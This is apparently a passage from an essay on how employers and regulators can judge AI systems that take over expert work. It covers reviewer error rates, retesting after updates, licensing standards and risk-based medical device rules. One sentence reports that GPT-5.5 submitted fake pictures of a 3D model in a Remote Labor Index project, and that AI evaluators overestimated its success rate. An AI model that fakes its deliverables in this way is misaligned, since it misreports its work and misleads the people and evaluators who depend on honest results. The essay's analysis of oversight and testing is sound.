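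Reviewers therefore need the source material, enough time and a list of what to look for. A manager who has learned that sloppy writing often means sloppy facts can't use that sign to check an AI manual that is always polished. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and evaluators could discover this only by opening the model. AI evaluators weren't a good substitute for people, since they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold.

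Review can also do harm when the reviewer rejects correct outputs. Suppose a reviewer rejects 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, as Dong and colleagues' raters did, and replaces each rejected output with one that is right 80% of the time.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs before review | Errors fixed | New errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 16 | 146 |
| 50 | 18 | 19 | 51 |

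The same reviewer improves a weak system's output but not a better system's. This may partly explain why doctors with AI help have sometimes done worse than AI alone. The employer may still have reason to keep the review, because the 18 errors the reviewer fixes could be much more serious than the 19 the reviewer introduces. It might be better to let the reviewer flag problems but require evidence, such as a line in the booking file, before anyone changes the output.

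### When the system or the work changes

A test result applies to one version of a system. Penda designed its tool so that it could change models at any time. This makes it easy to avoid MYCIN's fate, but a trial of GPT-4o doesn't test its replacement. An update can fix many old errors and add a few new ones. MYCIN's developers advised keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change, which is even easier now. The library would also need new cases, because the old ones wouldn't reflect changes in the work itself.

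The employer also needs people who can tell when the work has changed. If a golf club dismisses its concierges, it may have nobody left who knows that members have started asking for something the manuals don't cover. After a few years, it would also have no recent human work to compare the system with.

### Are human experts held to a lower standard?

A new concierge isn't expected to have written 30,000 manuals without causing a disaster. *The Problem of Evaluation* notes that people usually accept someone as an expert on the basis of training, experience, publications and recommendations. It can therefore seem unfair to demand large trials of AI systems. If a system is better than the available experts, every year of extra testing also leaves people with worse work.

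The objection is right that AI's performance should be compared with that of whoever would otherwise do the work. MYCIN's developers originally wanted most experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases, but their blind comparison showed that advice from Stanford's specialists didn't come close to that level of approval. In sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, the alternative to AI may be an overworked clinician with no specialist to call.

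However, a license is based on more evidence than an exam. Kenya's clinical officers study for three years and then work under supervision for another year, when colleagues see how they handle unusual cases. Employers also have long experience of how people with this training tend to fail. They have much less experience with AI, whose weaknesses can be hard to predict from its strengths, as KataGo's losses to weak opponents showed.

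A new doctor starts with a few patients, while a new model can advise millions of people in its first week, and its errors may all fall on the same kind of case. It is therefore reasonable to require more evidence about the model. That evidence is also easier to collect, since a model can attempt 10,000 test cases in a day. The fairest equivalent of a doctor's supervised year would be to start the model on a small share of the work, check that share closely and expand it as the results come in.

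### How much evidence is enough

Medical regulators already set stricter requirements where mistakes could do more harm. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in the highest class if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Outside reviewers examine products in higher classes more closely, and makers must keep collecting safety data after a product goes on sale.

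In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk device can often get clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This comparison can leave open whether either device improves patients' health. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline for drugs is more demanding, since companies would be expected to justify a non-inferiority margin by what the loss it allows would mean for patients.

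Some software that advises clinicians is also exempt from US medical device regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A system that replaced the clinician couldn't meet that condition. Since 2022, US law has also allowed device makers to get a plan for future changes authorized in advance, so they don't need a new application for each update the plan covers.

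Most expert work has no such regulator, so employers have to decide for themselves. MYCIN's developers listed nine stages in building a system, and a formal test of its performance was only the fourth. The later stages included tests of whether users accept the system, a long field trial, studies of its usefulness on a large scale and a release with "firm plans for maintenance and updating". A golf club doesn't need all of that for a welcome letter. The checks an employer needs depend on how bad a mistake could be, whether anyone can undo it and how soon somebody would notice.

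| Use | Likely harm from a mistake | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters that staff read before sending | Minor, and easy to prevent | A blind comparison on the club's own letters |
| Writing booking manuals | Wrong charges, which the club can refund | A blind comparison, a search for serious errors and a trial period |
| Approving bookings without staff | Losses that grow if members find a loophole | Adversarial probing, a limit on losses and regular checks of the logs |
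| Choosing drugs for suspected meningitis | Death or permanent injury | Trials that measure patients' outcomes, continued monitoring and a doctor who can step in |

Monitoring can replace some of the evidence needed in advance, but only if people notice mistakes quickly. A member who is charged twice will complain the same day. But if the system misses a slow-growing cancer, the patient may feel fine for a year, and by then it could have missed the same sign in thousands of others.
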